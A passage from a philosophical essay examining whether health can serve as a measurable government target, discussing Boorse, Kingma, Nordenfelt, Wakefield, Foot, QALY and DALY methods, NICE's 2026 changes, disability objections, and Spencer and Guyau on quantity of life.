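*Universal tooth decay.* If almost everyone has tooth decay, it seems to be normal. Boorse answered that decay attacks different teeth in different people, so any particular tooth is typically sound and a decayed one is below the norm. This answer doesn't cover damage that is the same in everyone, such as lung irritation from polluted air. He therefore proposed amending his definition of disease to include any internal state in which environmental agents limit a functional ability, however common that state is. He accepted that the amended definition would still rule out a universal genetic disease. According to *The dental anomaly*, he later decided that the cases needing the amendment were too few to justify a two-part definition, and called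 tooth decay normal. The minister would do better with the amendment, because without it, smoke that harmed everyone's lungs equally would not count as making anyone less healthy.

*Chosen infertility.* A man who has a vasectomy after his third child can no longer reproduce, and is delighted with the result. In his 2014 restatement, reproduced in *Learning from disability studies to introduce the role of the individual*, Boorse changed "survival and reproduction" to "survival or reproduction". The operation therefore leaves the man with a pathological condition, even though it doesn't threaten his life. Boorse can accept this, since he remarked in 1977 that sterility might be a blessing to parents of large families in a world without contraception. But a minister who targeted health in this sense would have to record every vasectomy as a loss, and could improve her figures by closing vasectomy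 clinics.

*Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* points out that the parts whose functions matter can be psychological as well as bodily. Boorse holds that homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function, but he adds that this doesn't make it bad or mean that anyone should treat it. Someone who finds the classification insulting may be hearing "disease" in its everyday, evaluative sense. The minister can't defend the classification by separating disease from badness, because her target requires her to reduce whatever she counts as disease. If a programme could make gay people heterosexual, she would have to count it as an improvement in health, even if they were content as they were.

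### Choosing whom to compare

In *What is it to be healthy?* (2007), Elselijn Kingma argues that Boorse's definition already depends on values. Whether a person counts as healthy can depend on the group, or reference class, used for comparison. A heavy drinker's liver is diseased compared with those of other men his age, but normal compared only with those of other heavy drinkers. Boorse needs to explain why age and sex define proper reference classes and heavy drinking doesn't. He can't exclude heavy drinkers on the grounds that their livers are diseased, because he uses reference classes to define disease.

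Kingma argues that no part of the phrase "natural class of organisms of uniform functional design" separates proper reference classes from improper ones. People with Down's syndrome occur in nature, just as men do, and they too share many features that have a genetic cause. "Design" might mean a variation that natural selection maintains, but selection also maintains sickle-cell anaemia. She grants that facts determine both that she is a woman and that she is short-sighted, but she denies that any fact makes women a proper reference class and short-sighted people an improper one.

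Kingma imagines a rival theory that is the same as Boorse's except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. Under that theory, gay men function normally for their class, so homosexuality isn't a disease. Anyone deciding whether it is a disease must first choose between the two theories, and Kingma thinks this choice may reflect ideas about which sexual attractions are normal.

One critic, Jakub Wiśniewski, proposed a test that uses only facts. A group is a proper reference class if its shared features don't reduce its members' prospects of survival and reproduction below the species average. Kingma (2012) replied in *A note on being healthy* that women outlive men in nearly all societies, so men as a group might fail the test.

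Boorse himself replied that he is describing a concept doctors already have, so there is nothing to choose. He compared this to defining a mare as an adult female mammal instead of an adult female horse, which would make a sow a mare (reported in Werkhoven 2020, *Health and Reference Classes*). That definition would be wrong because people don't use the word that way, and finding this out requires no value judgement. Werkhoven objects that anyone who knows English knows that mares are horses, but understanding the word "disease" doesn't tell anyone whether homosexuality is one. Critics can also say that doctors' usage reflects doctors' values.

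The evidence about usage doesn't clearly favour Boorse either. He has said that rival concepts of disease "exist only in the minds of philosophers". But Binney finds that doctors compare the bone density of older women, and even older men, with that of young women to predict fractures. They chose the comparison that best identified people at risk of harm, although they knew that bones typically weaken with age. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) similarly argues that doctors diagnosing low bone density in children adjust their reference classes using what they already know about health and disease.

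Kingma is right that Boorse has not shown that the facts alone determine his reference classes, but it doesn't follow that his definition is circular. As Werkhoven points out, a person can understand "statistically normal for women of this age" without first knowing who is healthy, even if beliefs about who is healthy led someone to choose that comparison. Kingma also allows that once the classes are fixed, deciding whether a patient has a disease requires no further value judgement.

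The minister could therefore measure disease as Boorse defines it without judging what is good, but she would have no general reason to think that reducing it was worthwhile. She could change the reference classes until the definition covered only conditions worth preventing, but she would first have to decide which conditions those are, without help from the definition.

### Definitions that include value

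Other accounts openly include value in the definition of health. The WHO's constitution, which came into force in 1948, defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being" and adds that it is more than the absence of disease. If health means this, it is good for people by definition. But a minister who turned to health to avoid choosing a theory of wellbeing would have to choose one anyway before she could measure it. Almost everyone also falls short of "complete" wellbeing, and the definition provides no way to rank them.

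Boorse had another objection to defining health as more than the absence of disease. Doctors who treat disease all try to bring the body's functions up to the species norm, but improvements beyond the norm go in different directions. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that her body allows, so someone has to decide which is worth more. Boorse thought people should argue for such ideals openly, without calling them health to make them seem as objective as medicine.

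The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt held that a person is completely healthy if her body and mind enable her to reach all her vital goals in ordinary circumstances. Her vital goals are the things she needs to be at least minimally happy over the long term. His definition handles the hard cases better. A vasectomy doesn't make a man less healthy if he wants no more children, and an old woman who can no longer walk to see her friends may be in poor health even if most women her age can't either.

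Nordenfelt also complained that on Boorse's definition a single dead cell is enough to make a person unhealthy. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, repeats his answer that everybody has some pathology, and that one dead cell is a trivial example. This answer may work for pathologists, but it means that nobody is perfectly healthy, so a minister would need to know *how* unhealthy people are. Boorse's 1977 paper discusses grading conditions by their total distance from the species norm, but gives no rule for comparing a lost sense of smell with a weak heart. Health economists make such comparisons using health weights, which they get by asking people to judge how bad the conditions are.

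Nordenfelt understands happiness roughly as a person's sense that her life is as she wants it to be. An investigator can ask about this without judging whether she wants the right things, so this part of his definition of health needn't be circular. But someone has to decide how much happiness is "minimal", which amounts to deciding what kind of life is good enough. The definition also makes health valuable because it enables people to be happy, so a government that chose health because it doubted whether it could measure happiness would still be relying on happiness.

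Jerome Wakefield argues that a person has a disorder if some mechanism in her body or mind fails to do what natural selection designed it to do, and the failure harms her by the standards of her culture. He calls this a hybrid of fact and value. This definition allows him to defend the American Psychiatric Association's decision in 1973 to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder. Robert Spitzer, who justified the decision at the time, held that homosexuality could be harmless even if it involved a biological dysfunction.

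Boorse answers that medicine recognises many harmless diseases. About a tenth of the population has athlete's foot at any time, and many of those people don't know it, but dermatology textbooks call it a disease at every stage. Most cases of emphysema, a disease that destroys the walls of the lung's air spaces, never cause symptoms. These examples are good evidence of how doctors use the word "disease". But Wakefield's harm condition is more useful to the minister, since she has little reason to spend money on treating a fungal infection that does no harm.

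The harm condition requires a value judgement, though not necessarily the minister's. She could record what her society regards as harmful, much as an official can record that a bather finds the warmth desirable. But a society's view of harm can change. In 1973 American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder, so the number of Americans with an official disorder fell, although the people themselves had not changed. If the minister merely followed her society's standards, she would have to say that the old and new counts were each correct when doctors made them. To say that the psychiatrists had corrected a mistake, she would need to judge for herself whether being gay is harmful.

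### The health of a society

Stephen wanted to measure the health of a whole society instead of the happiness of its members. He argued that moral rules roughly describe the conditions a society's vitality depends on. In his view, courage, temperance and truthfulness are virtues because a society without them would grow weaker. He didn't think aiming at health would make people much less happy, because he held that what gives pleasure and what preserves life must tend to coincide. The idea is plausible for basic needs, because animals that enjoyed starving would leave few descendants.

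Sidgwick took Stephen's "health" to mean only what tends to preserve a society. He agreed that preserving society is morality's most indispensable task, and that it may have been almost the only one when human communities were struggling to survive. But he doubted that aiming only at preservation would produce the most happiness, since equally durable societies may differ greatly in how happy they are. Cultivated people greatly value the pleasures of art, which do nothing to preserve a society, and much of refined morality consists in sparing people pains that threaten nobody's survival.

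Sidgwick also objected that social health was no easier to measure than happiness, because sociologists knew so little. Stephen's own first chapter includes the heading "Sociology as vague as psychology". The comparison is now worse for Stephen, because researchers can at least ask people how happy they are, while anyone who wants to know whether a custom preserves a society may have to wait generations and then work out which of many customs made the difference.

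Stephen could avoid the objection about happiness by counting only the preservation of desirable existence as health. But Sidgwick wrote in a footnote that if "desirable" means happy, "health" is just a new name for the utilitarian's problem. If "desirable" means something else, moralists must return to the old dispute about what is ultimately good. Sidgwick didn't think Stephen intended either meaning.

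The Spectator added an objection about moral reformers. Socrates' teaching seemed to threaten the bonds that held Greek society together. By Stephen's test, a high-minded Greek would have had to condemn the teaching or predict that a healthier society would follow the collapse of the old one, and no ordinary person could have been confident of that. If Stephen replied that people can judge reformers only in hindsight, his criterion would be of no use to people deciding whether to support them.

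### A norm in the life of a species

Philippa Foot defended a different kind of natural standard in *Natural Goodness* (2001), beginning with plants and animals. The statement "wolves hunt in packs" remains true even if a particular wolf eats with the pack but never joins the hunt. Such statements describe how a species lives and needn't be true of most of its members. "Mayflies breed before they die" is true, for example, although most mayflies die too young to breed. According to Foot, these statements provide a standard for judging individuals. The wolf that never hunts is defective as a wolf, just as an oak with shallow roots is defective as an oak.

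Philippa Foot thought that people judge human character in the same way they judge the roots of an oak. Human beings depend on one another's promises, so someone who breaks promises lightly has a defect of will. This directly challenges Moore, because once a botanist knows what roots do for an oak, there seems to be nothing more to discover about whether deep roots are good ones.

Foot's standard also avoids some of Boorse's difficulties. Her standard isn't an average, so tooth decay would still be a defect if everyone had it. She regarded the inability to have children as a defect, but not the choice to remain childless, since a good human life involves more than survival and reproduction.

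Her account is most vulnerable on that last point. For oaks and wolves, the standard depends on what they need to survive and reproduce. If the same were true of people, natural goodness might include some terrible behaviour. Male lions often kill the cubs of rivals when they take over a pride, and this is part of how lions live. If raiding their neighbours had helped our ancestors leave more descendants, raiding might be as natural for human beings as keeping promises.

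Foot can answer that human good is different, because people act for reasons and can recognise that raiding is cruel. But then she has to decide which parts of human life belong to living well before she can say what counts as a defect, and she can't decide that from biology alone. In a related argument, John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf could know that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why *it* should join in.

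Foot denied that this question makes sense for human beings once someone has shown what a good person would do, because she thought being a good human being includes acting on good reasons. This may be right, but it means nobody can identify a good human being without first judging which reasons are good, whereas a forester can measure an oak's roots without such a judgement.

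## Health as a number: QALYs and DALYs

A minister who accepts Boorse's or Foot's definition of health still can't tell whether a painful hip is worse than depression, or by how much. Health economists try to find out by asking members of the public how much life they would give up to avoid each condition. The answers determine the weights in the QALY, which is probably the most widely used of governments' proxies for the good.

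### From a questionnaire to a weight

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund, prefers a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), patients rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels of severity for each of these five areas. A patient with slight trouble walking, moderate pain and no other problems is in state 21131, one of 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states.

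This profile doesn't show how bad moderate pain is compared with trouble walking. To find out, researchers use the *time trade-off*. An interviewer asks a respondent to compare living in a health state for ten years and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If ten years in the state seem as good to her as six in full health, the state gets the weight 6/10 = 0.6. Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead a weight of 0.

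Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in the worst health states. For them, the interviewer adds ten healthy years to the start of the imagined life. Suppose a woman is indifferent between ten healthy years followed by ten in the state, and seven healthy years alone. The ten years in the state cancel out three healthy ones, so each has a weight of −0.3.

*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the weights that NICE is now adopting, based on 1,200 interviews with UK adults that together covered 102 health states. The researchers dropped answers that participants said they would reconsider. Because they could not ask about every state, they used a statistical model to estimate weights for the rest.

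The weights make it possible to compare a longer life with a healthier one. Suppose a patient can live ten more years with a condition weighted 0.6, or have an operation that leaves her seven years at 0.9. Ten years at 0.6 is 6 QALYs and seven at 0.9 is 6.3, so the operation is better. If the condition's weight were above 0.63, she should refuse the operation. At 0.7, for example, ten years with the condition would be 7 QALYs.

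An error of that size is easy to make. The method assumes that someone who would give up four years out of ten would also give up eight out of twenty, and that she cares as much about a distant year as about the next one. But suppose that people care 5% less about each year than about the one before. They then give up distant years cheaply, and their answers make the condition look worse than they think it is. The correct weight is

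(1 − 0.95⁶) / (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.66.

The same correction raises 0.9 to about 0.92. The operation now produces 6.45 QALYs and living with the condition produces 6.6, so the advice changes even though her answers are the same.

### The DALY

Studies of global health more often use the *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY. Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez developed it in the early 1990s for the Global Burden of Disease, a study of death and illness around the world. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, so the aim is to reduce the total. The weights run in the opposite direction to the QALY's, from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as death:

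DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its disability weight).

Suppose a woman goes blind at 40 and dies at 60, when her remaining life expectancy in the study's reference table is 25 years. If blindness has a weight of 0.195, she loses 25 years to early death and 20 × 0.195 = 3.9 years to blindness, a total of 28.9 DALYs.

Panels of health professionals set the original weights. For the study's 2010 revision, Joshua Salomon and colleagues instead surveyed about 30,000 people, in their homes in five countries and over the internet. They described two people with different conditions and asked which was healthier. Each answer only ranks the two conditions, so a statistical model estimates the distance between them from how respondents split. An even split places the conditions at the same point, an 84% majority places them one standard deviation apart,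 and a 98% majority places them about two apart. The researchers then placed the conditions on a scale between full health and death by asking some respondents to compare programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that prevent illness.

This method has the same weakness as Edgeworth's unit of pleasure, because it infers the size of a difference from how easily people notice it. Nearly everyone would say that a man who has lost two fingers is less healthy than a man who has lost one, though the difference is small. The problem is probably milder in the actual survey of 220 health states, since most pairs differed in kind.

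The survey's question also changed what the weights measured. Salomon's group held that they measure loss of health, not loss of welfare. Someone may think going blind would be a disaster for her and still describe a fit blind man as fairly healthy. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 in earlier versions to 0.195, which reduces the loss in the example above from 37 DALYs to 28.9. Complete deafness got a weight of only 0.033, which a later revision raised to 0.215 after the researchers changed the descriptions they read to respondents. The health economist Erik Nord objected that it was unclear what people meant when they called one person "healthier" than another, and the change in the deafness weight supports his objection.

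### Health or the value of health?

In *Valuing Health* (2015), Daniel Hausman argues that no such scale can measure how much health people have, because health itself has no quantity. If two patients have the same pain and one of them also can't walk, the other is healthier. But if one is in pain and the other can't walk, neither the facts about how their bodies work nor Boorse's theory determines who is healthier overall.

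Hausman thinks that people who rank pain against immobility are judging what those health states are worth, even when the interviewer asks only who is healthier. The scale therefore measures the value of health, in his view. Comparing a toolbox that lacks a hammer with one that lacks a saw raises a similar difficulty. A carpenter can say which she would rather have, but she is then judging what the tools are worth to her.

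Salomon's group could reply that people in very different countries gave similar answers. Most of the surveys' results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, although Bangladesh's was 0.75. But people may agree because they want similar things. Almost everyone wants to be able to walk and to avoid pain. The agreement is good evidence that the weights are stable, but Hausman can accept that without giving up his claim about what they measure.

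If the scale measures value, its users have to specify which kind. Hausman distinguishes how good a health state is for the person in it from how much it should matter to public policy. He thinks a liberal state should be concerned with suffering and with how far a condition limits what people can do, and should let people decide what makes their lives go well.

John Broome, a philosopher who trained as an economist, argues that if officials use QALYs to find out which treatment does more good, then QALYs must measure how good the results are for the people who get them. A weight of 0.6 should mean that a year in a health state is six tenths as good for someone as a healthy year. The time trade-off shows only what people prefer, and they may be wrong about what is good for them.

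Broome also doubts that anyone can separate health's contribution to wellbeing from that of everything else. A stiff finger harms a violinist far more than a singer, so a single weight for stiff fingers is at best an average of very different losses. He concludes that the burden of disease has to be measured by wellbeing as a whole. A minister who accepts this needs something like the WELLBY, with all its difficulties, and loses the main practical advantage of measuring health alone, which is that she can ignore the rest of people's lives.

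### Patients and the public

The patients who fill in the questionnaire usually have no part in setting the weights. NICE requires weights from a representative sample of the UK population, most of whom have never been in the states they are judging. In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance reported that members of the public gave life on dialysis a weight of 0.39, while dialysis patients gave it 0.56. Researchers have found that patients also give higher weights than the public for many other chronic conditions.

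One possible reason is that healthy people tend to picture the shock of falling ill and overlook how far they would adapt. Another is that patients have found new things to enjoy or learned to expect less. A patient who has found new interests is better off than the public imagines. Lowered expectations also raise the weight, but it is less clear that they make anyone better off.

Patients could lose as well as gain if NICE used their own weights instead of the public's. Suppose a kidney transplant raises a dialysis patient's weight to 0.8. The public rates life on dialysis at 0.39, so each year with the new kidney is a gain of 0.41 QALYs. Patients rate it at 0.56, which reduces the gain to 0.24 and makes transplants look much less worthwhile. Dialysis itself looks better under the patients' weights, because each year that it keeps someone alive counts for more. In general, higher weights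 for a condition favour treatments that keep people alive with it over treatments that relieve it.

The usual argument for using the public's weights is that taxpayers fund the health service, may need any of its treatments one day, and have no special stake in one disease, so they should decide what it buys. The argument for using patients' weights is that patients know what their condition is like. However, a 2006 study of people with colostomies, who pass waste into a bag through an opening in the abdomen, found that former patients gave the condition lower weights than current patients did, though both groups had lived with it. Either the former patients remembered it as worse than it was or the current patients were making the best of it, and we can't tell which from their experience alone.

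Members of the public also differ in how they weight health states. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, used an online survey to construct a separate set of weights for each of 874 people. A doctor could use such a set to advise the person who supplied it. A health service that buys a drug for everyone with a disease still needs a single set. Using the public's weights is reasonable if they express how citizens want to spend their money, but they are poor evidence of how well patients' lives are going.

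### The disability objection

Suppose two people have the same heart disease, and a drug would give each of them ten more years. One is otherwise healthy. The other has used a wheelchair since birth, and her health state has a weight of 0.7. Treating the first adds 10 QALYs and treating the second adds 7, so if there is only enough of the drug for one, anyone who maximises QALYs will treat the first. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because the second patient's disability becomes a reason to let her die. DREDF, an American disability rights group, makes the legal case in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that the adjustment devalues disabled people's lives and reduces coverage of treatments they rely on.

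Health economists reply that bodies such as NICE decide whether a drug is worth buying for everyone with the heart disease, not which individual patients should get it, so the woman in the wheelchair gets it too. This is a good answer for the heart drug, but not for a drug that treats the disabling condition itself. A drug that adds a year of life with severe muscular dystrophy will produce fewer QALYs than one that adds a year of otherwise healthy life.

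Economists have a better reply: ignoring disability would also harm disabled people. If the woman's state had a weight of 1, saving her life would count fully, but a treatment that let her walk would add nothing. The same low weight that gives the treatment its value makes saving her life count for less. Any measure that multiplies time by a single weight has this conflict.

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses the value of drugs, also reports a measure that avoids part of this problem. The *equal value of life years gained* gives every added year the same weight, and also counts improvements in the years a patient would have lived anyway. But if one drug gives patients five more years at a quality weight of 0.5 and another gives them five more at 0.8, this measure rates the two equally, although every patient would choose the second. DREDF argues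 that using this measure alongside the QALY doesn't make the QALY lawful.

American law now partly reflects the objectors' view. A provision of the Affordable Care Act in the U.S. Code (2010) forbids the health secretary to use a QALY threshold to decide what Medicare, the federal programme for older and some disabled people, will cover or pay. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) bars organisations that receive federal health funding from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people equal access to treatment.

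The 2024 rule concerns added years of life, where the heart patient's complaint is strongest. PIPC, a patients' advocacy group, wanted a wider ban. Its *HHS Finalizes the Regulations on Section 504 of the Rehab Act* quotes the health department's view that discounting quality of life to limit a disabled person's treatment would probably break a different section of the rules. The department proposed an amendment in December 2025, but it concerns whether gender dysphoria counts as a disability, according to Alston & Bird's *Health Care Week in Review December 19, 2025*.

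Some members of Congress want to go further. The House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 to ban QALYs from all federally funded health programmes, as the Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of ‘quality-adjusted life years’* reported, but the bill didn't become law. A successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), would also forbid measures that give less value to extending the lives of elderly or terminally ill people. It would require an official report on how QALYs harm people with intellectual disabilities, which presupposes that they do. In June 2026, the legislation tracker Congress Docket's page *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) showed no progress since the bill went to committee a year earlier.

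Even where QALYs are banned, an insurer that can't pay for everything has to weigh relief from pain against added years of life when it compares treatments. Without a published weight, patients have a harder time seeing how an insurer made that comparison.

### Fairness between patients

A plain sum of QALYs takes no account of who gets them. Raising a hundred people's weights by 0.01 for ten years adds 10 QALYs, as does saving one person who then lives ten healthy years. Oregon's health planners ran into this problem in 1990, when they ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for the state's programme for poor people. Their first list, which they abandoned, put capping teeth above surgery for appendicitis, an illness that can kill if untreated. Capping a tooth does little good, but one appendix operation cost as much as a great many caps.

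One response is that the QALY measures only the size of a benefit, and that officials should consider fairness separately. Another is to include fairness in the number. NICE multiplies the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if the condition is severe enough. It judges severity by how many QALYs patients will lose to the condition, or by that loss as a share of the QALYs they would otherwise expect. Suppose a drug costs £20,000 per patient and adds half a QALY, so each QALY costs £40,000. With the higher multiplier, the half QALY counts as 0.85, and the cost per QALY falls to about £23,500.

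The severity multipliers partly answer the objection, but a QALY total that includes them measures how much NICE thinks the benefit should count, rather than how much health or wellbeing a treatment produces. No study of patients could show that a multiplier of 1.7 is correct and 1.5 is not.

### NICE's target in 2026

NICE compares the cost of each extra QALY with a threshold. For about twenty years the standard range was £20,000 to £30,000, and in April 2026 it rose to £25,000 to £35,000 (NICE 2026). The government agreed to the increase as part of a trade deal with the United States, according to a minister's House of Lords answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). The increase had little to do with new evidence about health. NICE held that elected governments should decide overall spending in a tax-funded health service. It expected the higher range to let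 it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses each year. It already carries out roughly 70 evaluations a year and reports that 91% end in approval.

A government that cared only about maximising QALYs might not have raised the threshold. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS gains one QALY for about every £13,000 of ordinary spending. If that is roughly right, a million pounds produces about 77 QALYs in existing services but only 29 when it buys a new drug at £35,000 per QALY. Even if the money for new drugs does not come out of existing services, the government could have spent it on those services instead. For very rare diseases, NICE can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because companies find it hard to develop and test drugs for so few patients.

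The weights are changing too. NICE had been using values from interviews in the early 1990s. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) presented a newer set for England, based on the answers of 996 people, but NICE declined to adopt it because an independent review raised concerns about the data and the modelling. On 27 August 2026 NICE confirmed that it would use the 2026 set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the drug industry's British trade association.

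Before deciding, NICE commissioned a study that recalculated 39 of its past decisions with the new weights.

| Type of medicine | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| For cancer | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| For other conditions, extends life | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| For other conditions, doesn't extend life | −37.0% | +58.8% |

Both calculations used the same drugs and trial results. The new weights for most states of ill health are higher than the old ones, so added years count for more and relief from symptoms counts for less. This resembles the effect of replacing the public's view of dialysis with the patients' view. The last row is the least certain because it comes from only 11 estimates, and most of those medicines produced very small gains to begin with. NICE expects modest price cuts to keep most of them available, but the trade association's analysis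 of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose access to some.

NICE's published list of groups who might lose by the change includes people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis, all of whom may count as disabled under British law. People with cancer, who also count as disabled, are likely to gain. NICE went ahead because it thought the new weights describe more accurately what the public now cares about, which is a good reason only if the public's preferences should decide.

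NICE can therefore use the QALY as a target without showing that it measures health, or that more of it is always better. The target works because NICE decides openly whose preferences count, how much extra weight severe illness gets and what a QALY is worth to the NHS, and applies the same rules to every drug. These decisions can be wrong, but people can challenge them. A woman with ulcerative colitis who thinks the new weights undervalue her treatment can find out whose preferences produced them, see how much they raise its cost per QALY, and argue that NICE should have asked different people.

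## Increase of life as the moral end

Spencer's quantity of life, like the QALY, is the length of a life multiplied by a second quantity. But Spencer's second quantity is activity, which a naturalist can observe without asking anyone what it is worth. If this measure works, a government could try to increase the quantity of life without first deciding what makes people happy or healthy.

### Length and breadth

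Spencer began with conduct, which he defined as acts adjusted to ends, and argued that some animals adjust their acts much better than others. The tiny creatures he called infusoria swim at random, bumping into food or into something that eats them, and nearly all die within hours. A rotifer, a slightly larger water animal, sucks in food with whirling hairs, anchors itself by its tail and contracts when threatened. An elephant can find food from far away, fight with its tusks and sweep off flies with a branch. Spencer called conduct "more evolved" when it adjusts acts to ends better, and he thought such conduct generally leads to a longer life.

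But length of life alone was not a good enough measure, because an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish. The oyster stays in its shell and takes food from the water that passes through it, while the cuttlefish explores, hunts and escapes from danger. Spencer thought the cuttlefish fits far more vital activity into any given period, so he estimated life by "multiplying its length into its breadth", where breadth is the amount of activity going on at once.

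Suppose the oyster lives for 20 years and the cuttlefish for 2. The cuttlefish then has more life only if its breadth is more than 10 times the oyster's, which depends on what the observer counts. Someone who counts kinds of behaviour might find two in the oyster and eight in the cuttlefish, so the oyster would have more life, by 40 units to 16. If the observer counts separate movements instead, the cuttlefish might make fifty times as many, and with the oyster's breadth set at 1, the cuttlefish would have more life, by 100 units to 20.

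Breadth has no unit, but an observer who knew what to count as a single activity could easily choose one, since doubling both animals' scores would not change which was ahead. Any consistent way of counting activities would give breadth an independent definition, but Spencer did not choose one and took it for granted that the cuttlefish has more life. An observer who picks whichever count puts the cuttlefish first is relying on a judgement she made before she measured anything.

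This was a serious fault when Spencer compared human beings. He claimed that the difference in lifespan between "savage" and "civilized" people understates the difference in their quantity of life, because life also includes thought, feeling and action. As evidence he described the complicated business of traders, professionals and politicians, but he did not list what a hunter has to notice, remember and decide while tracking an animal for a day. Like Edgeworth, he ranked whole peoples by a quantity he could not measure.

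Even if people agreed on how to count activities, it would be unclear why anyone should want more of them. A clerk who eats lunch while answering the phone and reading email is doing more at once than a colleague who sits listening to a string quartet, but few people would conclude that the clerk's lunch hour is better.

### Whose life counts

Spencer concluded that the best conduct produces the greatest totality of life in oneself, one's offspring and one's fellows at the same time. He described how animals come to take better care of their young, from the cod, which lays a million eggs so that two may live to spawn, to mammals that feed and protect a few offspring for months or years. He also thought that conduct is imperfect when one creature can live only at another's expense, as a hawk does when it feeds small birds to its brood. He therefore thought conduct could reach its highest form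 only in a permanently peaceful society whose members help one another to live fully.

To show that this agrees with ordinary morality, Spencer looked at how people use the word "good". A good knife cuts well, a good gun shoots far and straight, and a good mother meets her children's needs. In each case, he argued, "good" means well adapted to an end. But a good poison kills efficiently, and nobody thinks this makes poisoning right. Spencer recognised that a man may be good at business yet treat his dependants harshly. He answered that people use "good" most emphatically for conduct that helps others to live completely. This may be true, but it is a separate claim about which ends people approve of, and the examples of the knife and the gun don't support it.

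The three ends can also conflict. Spencer mentions a man who ruins himself by repeatedly lending money to a friend who loses it each time. People think he has carried self-sacrifice too far, and Spencer seems to agree. But to reach that verdict from the totality of life, someone would have to estimate how much life each man gained or lost and decide whether a unit of the friend's life counts as much as a unit of the lender's. Spencer thought such conflicts would fade as society became more peaceful, but that prediction doesn't help settle them now.

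Population raises a similar problem. A thousand people who each live for 80 years at a breadth of 1 have a total of 80,000 units of life. Two thousand people who each live for 50 years at a breadth of 0.9 have 90,000. If only the total matters, a government should prefer the larger population, even though its members live shorter and narrower lives. Spencer avoided this result by writing that parents should raise the "needful number" of young. But he would need to explain what that number is needed for, other than producing the greatest total.

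### Guyau on intensity and expansion

Spencer treated life as a means to pleasure. In *Outline of a Morality Without Obligation or Sanction* (1885), the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau (1854–88) instead took as his principle "the most intensive and extensive life possible", both physical and mental, and treated pleasure as a consequence of it.

Guyau's reason was that pleasure can't explain most of what living things do. Much behaviour comes from instincts and reflexes, which operate before anyone thinks about what would be pleasant. *Beyond Obligation* (Ansell-Pearson, 2015) explains that Guyau thought creatures build up a store of energy they need to use. They feel pleasure when they can use it and pain when something stops them, but they don't act only to get the pleasure. A child who has been indoors all day runs around the garden because she is full of energy, and enjoys running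 as a result.

In a passage quoted in La Presse Anarchiste's *J. M. Guyau et l'hédonisme* (2020), Guyau predicts that constantly increasing the intensity of one's life will turn out to be the same as constantly increasing the intensity of one's pleasure. He adds that hedonism can survive, but in second place. If he is right, an official could measure pleasure and use it as a sign of how intense life is, which is the opposite of what Spencer proposed. But Guyau gives no separate way to measure the intensity of life, so the official couldn't check whether pleasure was a reliable sign of it.

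Guyau called life "extensive" when it spreads to other people. He compared it to a fire, which keeps burning only by spreading, and pointed out that people want to have children, share their thoughts and tell others about their joys and sorrows. He concluded that pure egoism is "a mutilation of the self". This is an attractive description of generous people, but conquerors also extend their lives over others. Guyau held that in such conflicts a larger and more complete life should regulate a smaller and less complete one. Napoleon's life was larger than most by any count of activities, so Guyau can rank a kind neighbour above him only by judging the neighbour's life more complete. To make that judgement, he must already have decided what a complete life includes.

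Guyau also thought that dying for someone else could increase life, because a person can "concentrate a life in a moment of love and sacrifice". Suppose a woman who would have lived another 40 years at a breadth of 1 spends an hour rescuing a child and dies doing so. That hour would need a breadth of about 350,000 to make up for the years she lost, and it is hard to imagine what observation could confirm such a figure. It is much easier to defend her choice by pointing out that the child may now live another 70 years, but that defence only adds up the years of two people's lives and doesn't need his idea of intensity.

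Moore thought Guyau was a clearer example of the naturalistic fallacy than Spencer. Guyau could answer that he rejected absolute duties and described the sense of obligation as an expansive force that has become conscious of itself. This account may explain why generous people feel they must help others. Someone who feels no such force could accept the explanation and still see no reason to become more generous.

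### Sorley's circle

Guyau's difficulty with the word "complete" is an example of a more general problem that Sorley, in *On the Ethics of Naturalism* (1885), set out in detail. Sorley asked what "increase of life" could mean if it doesn't mean increase of pleasure. A biologist's definition of life was no use to him, because it has to be general enough to fit every way of living and so can't show which way is better. He mainly discussed two books that tried to give the phrase a more definite meaning, Edith Simcox's *Natural Law* and Stephen's *Science of Ethics*. His argument goes roughly like this:

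1. Evolution has preserved the impulses that helped our ancestors to live. The impulses that persist most strongly in people today may therefore show which actions increase life.
2. These impulses conflict. Kind feelings tend to come back after people suppress them, but so do selfish ones, and Darwin remarked that the wish for another man's property is as persistent as any desire. People therefore need an objective standard to choose between their impulses.
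3. Simcox's standard is the perfection of the human type, by which she means conformity to it.
4. The type can't be the average person, because species change and nobody has a duty to keep theirs as it is. It also can't be whatever best serves a purpose, as the best bow is the one that shoots farthest and truest, because nobody has shown what purpose human beings serve. That leaves Stephen's view that the typical organism is the one with the strongest vitality.
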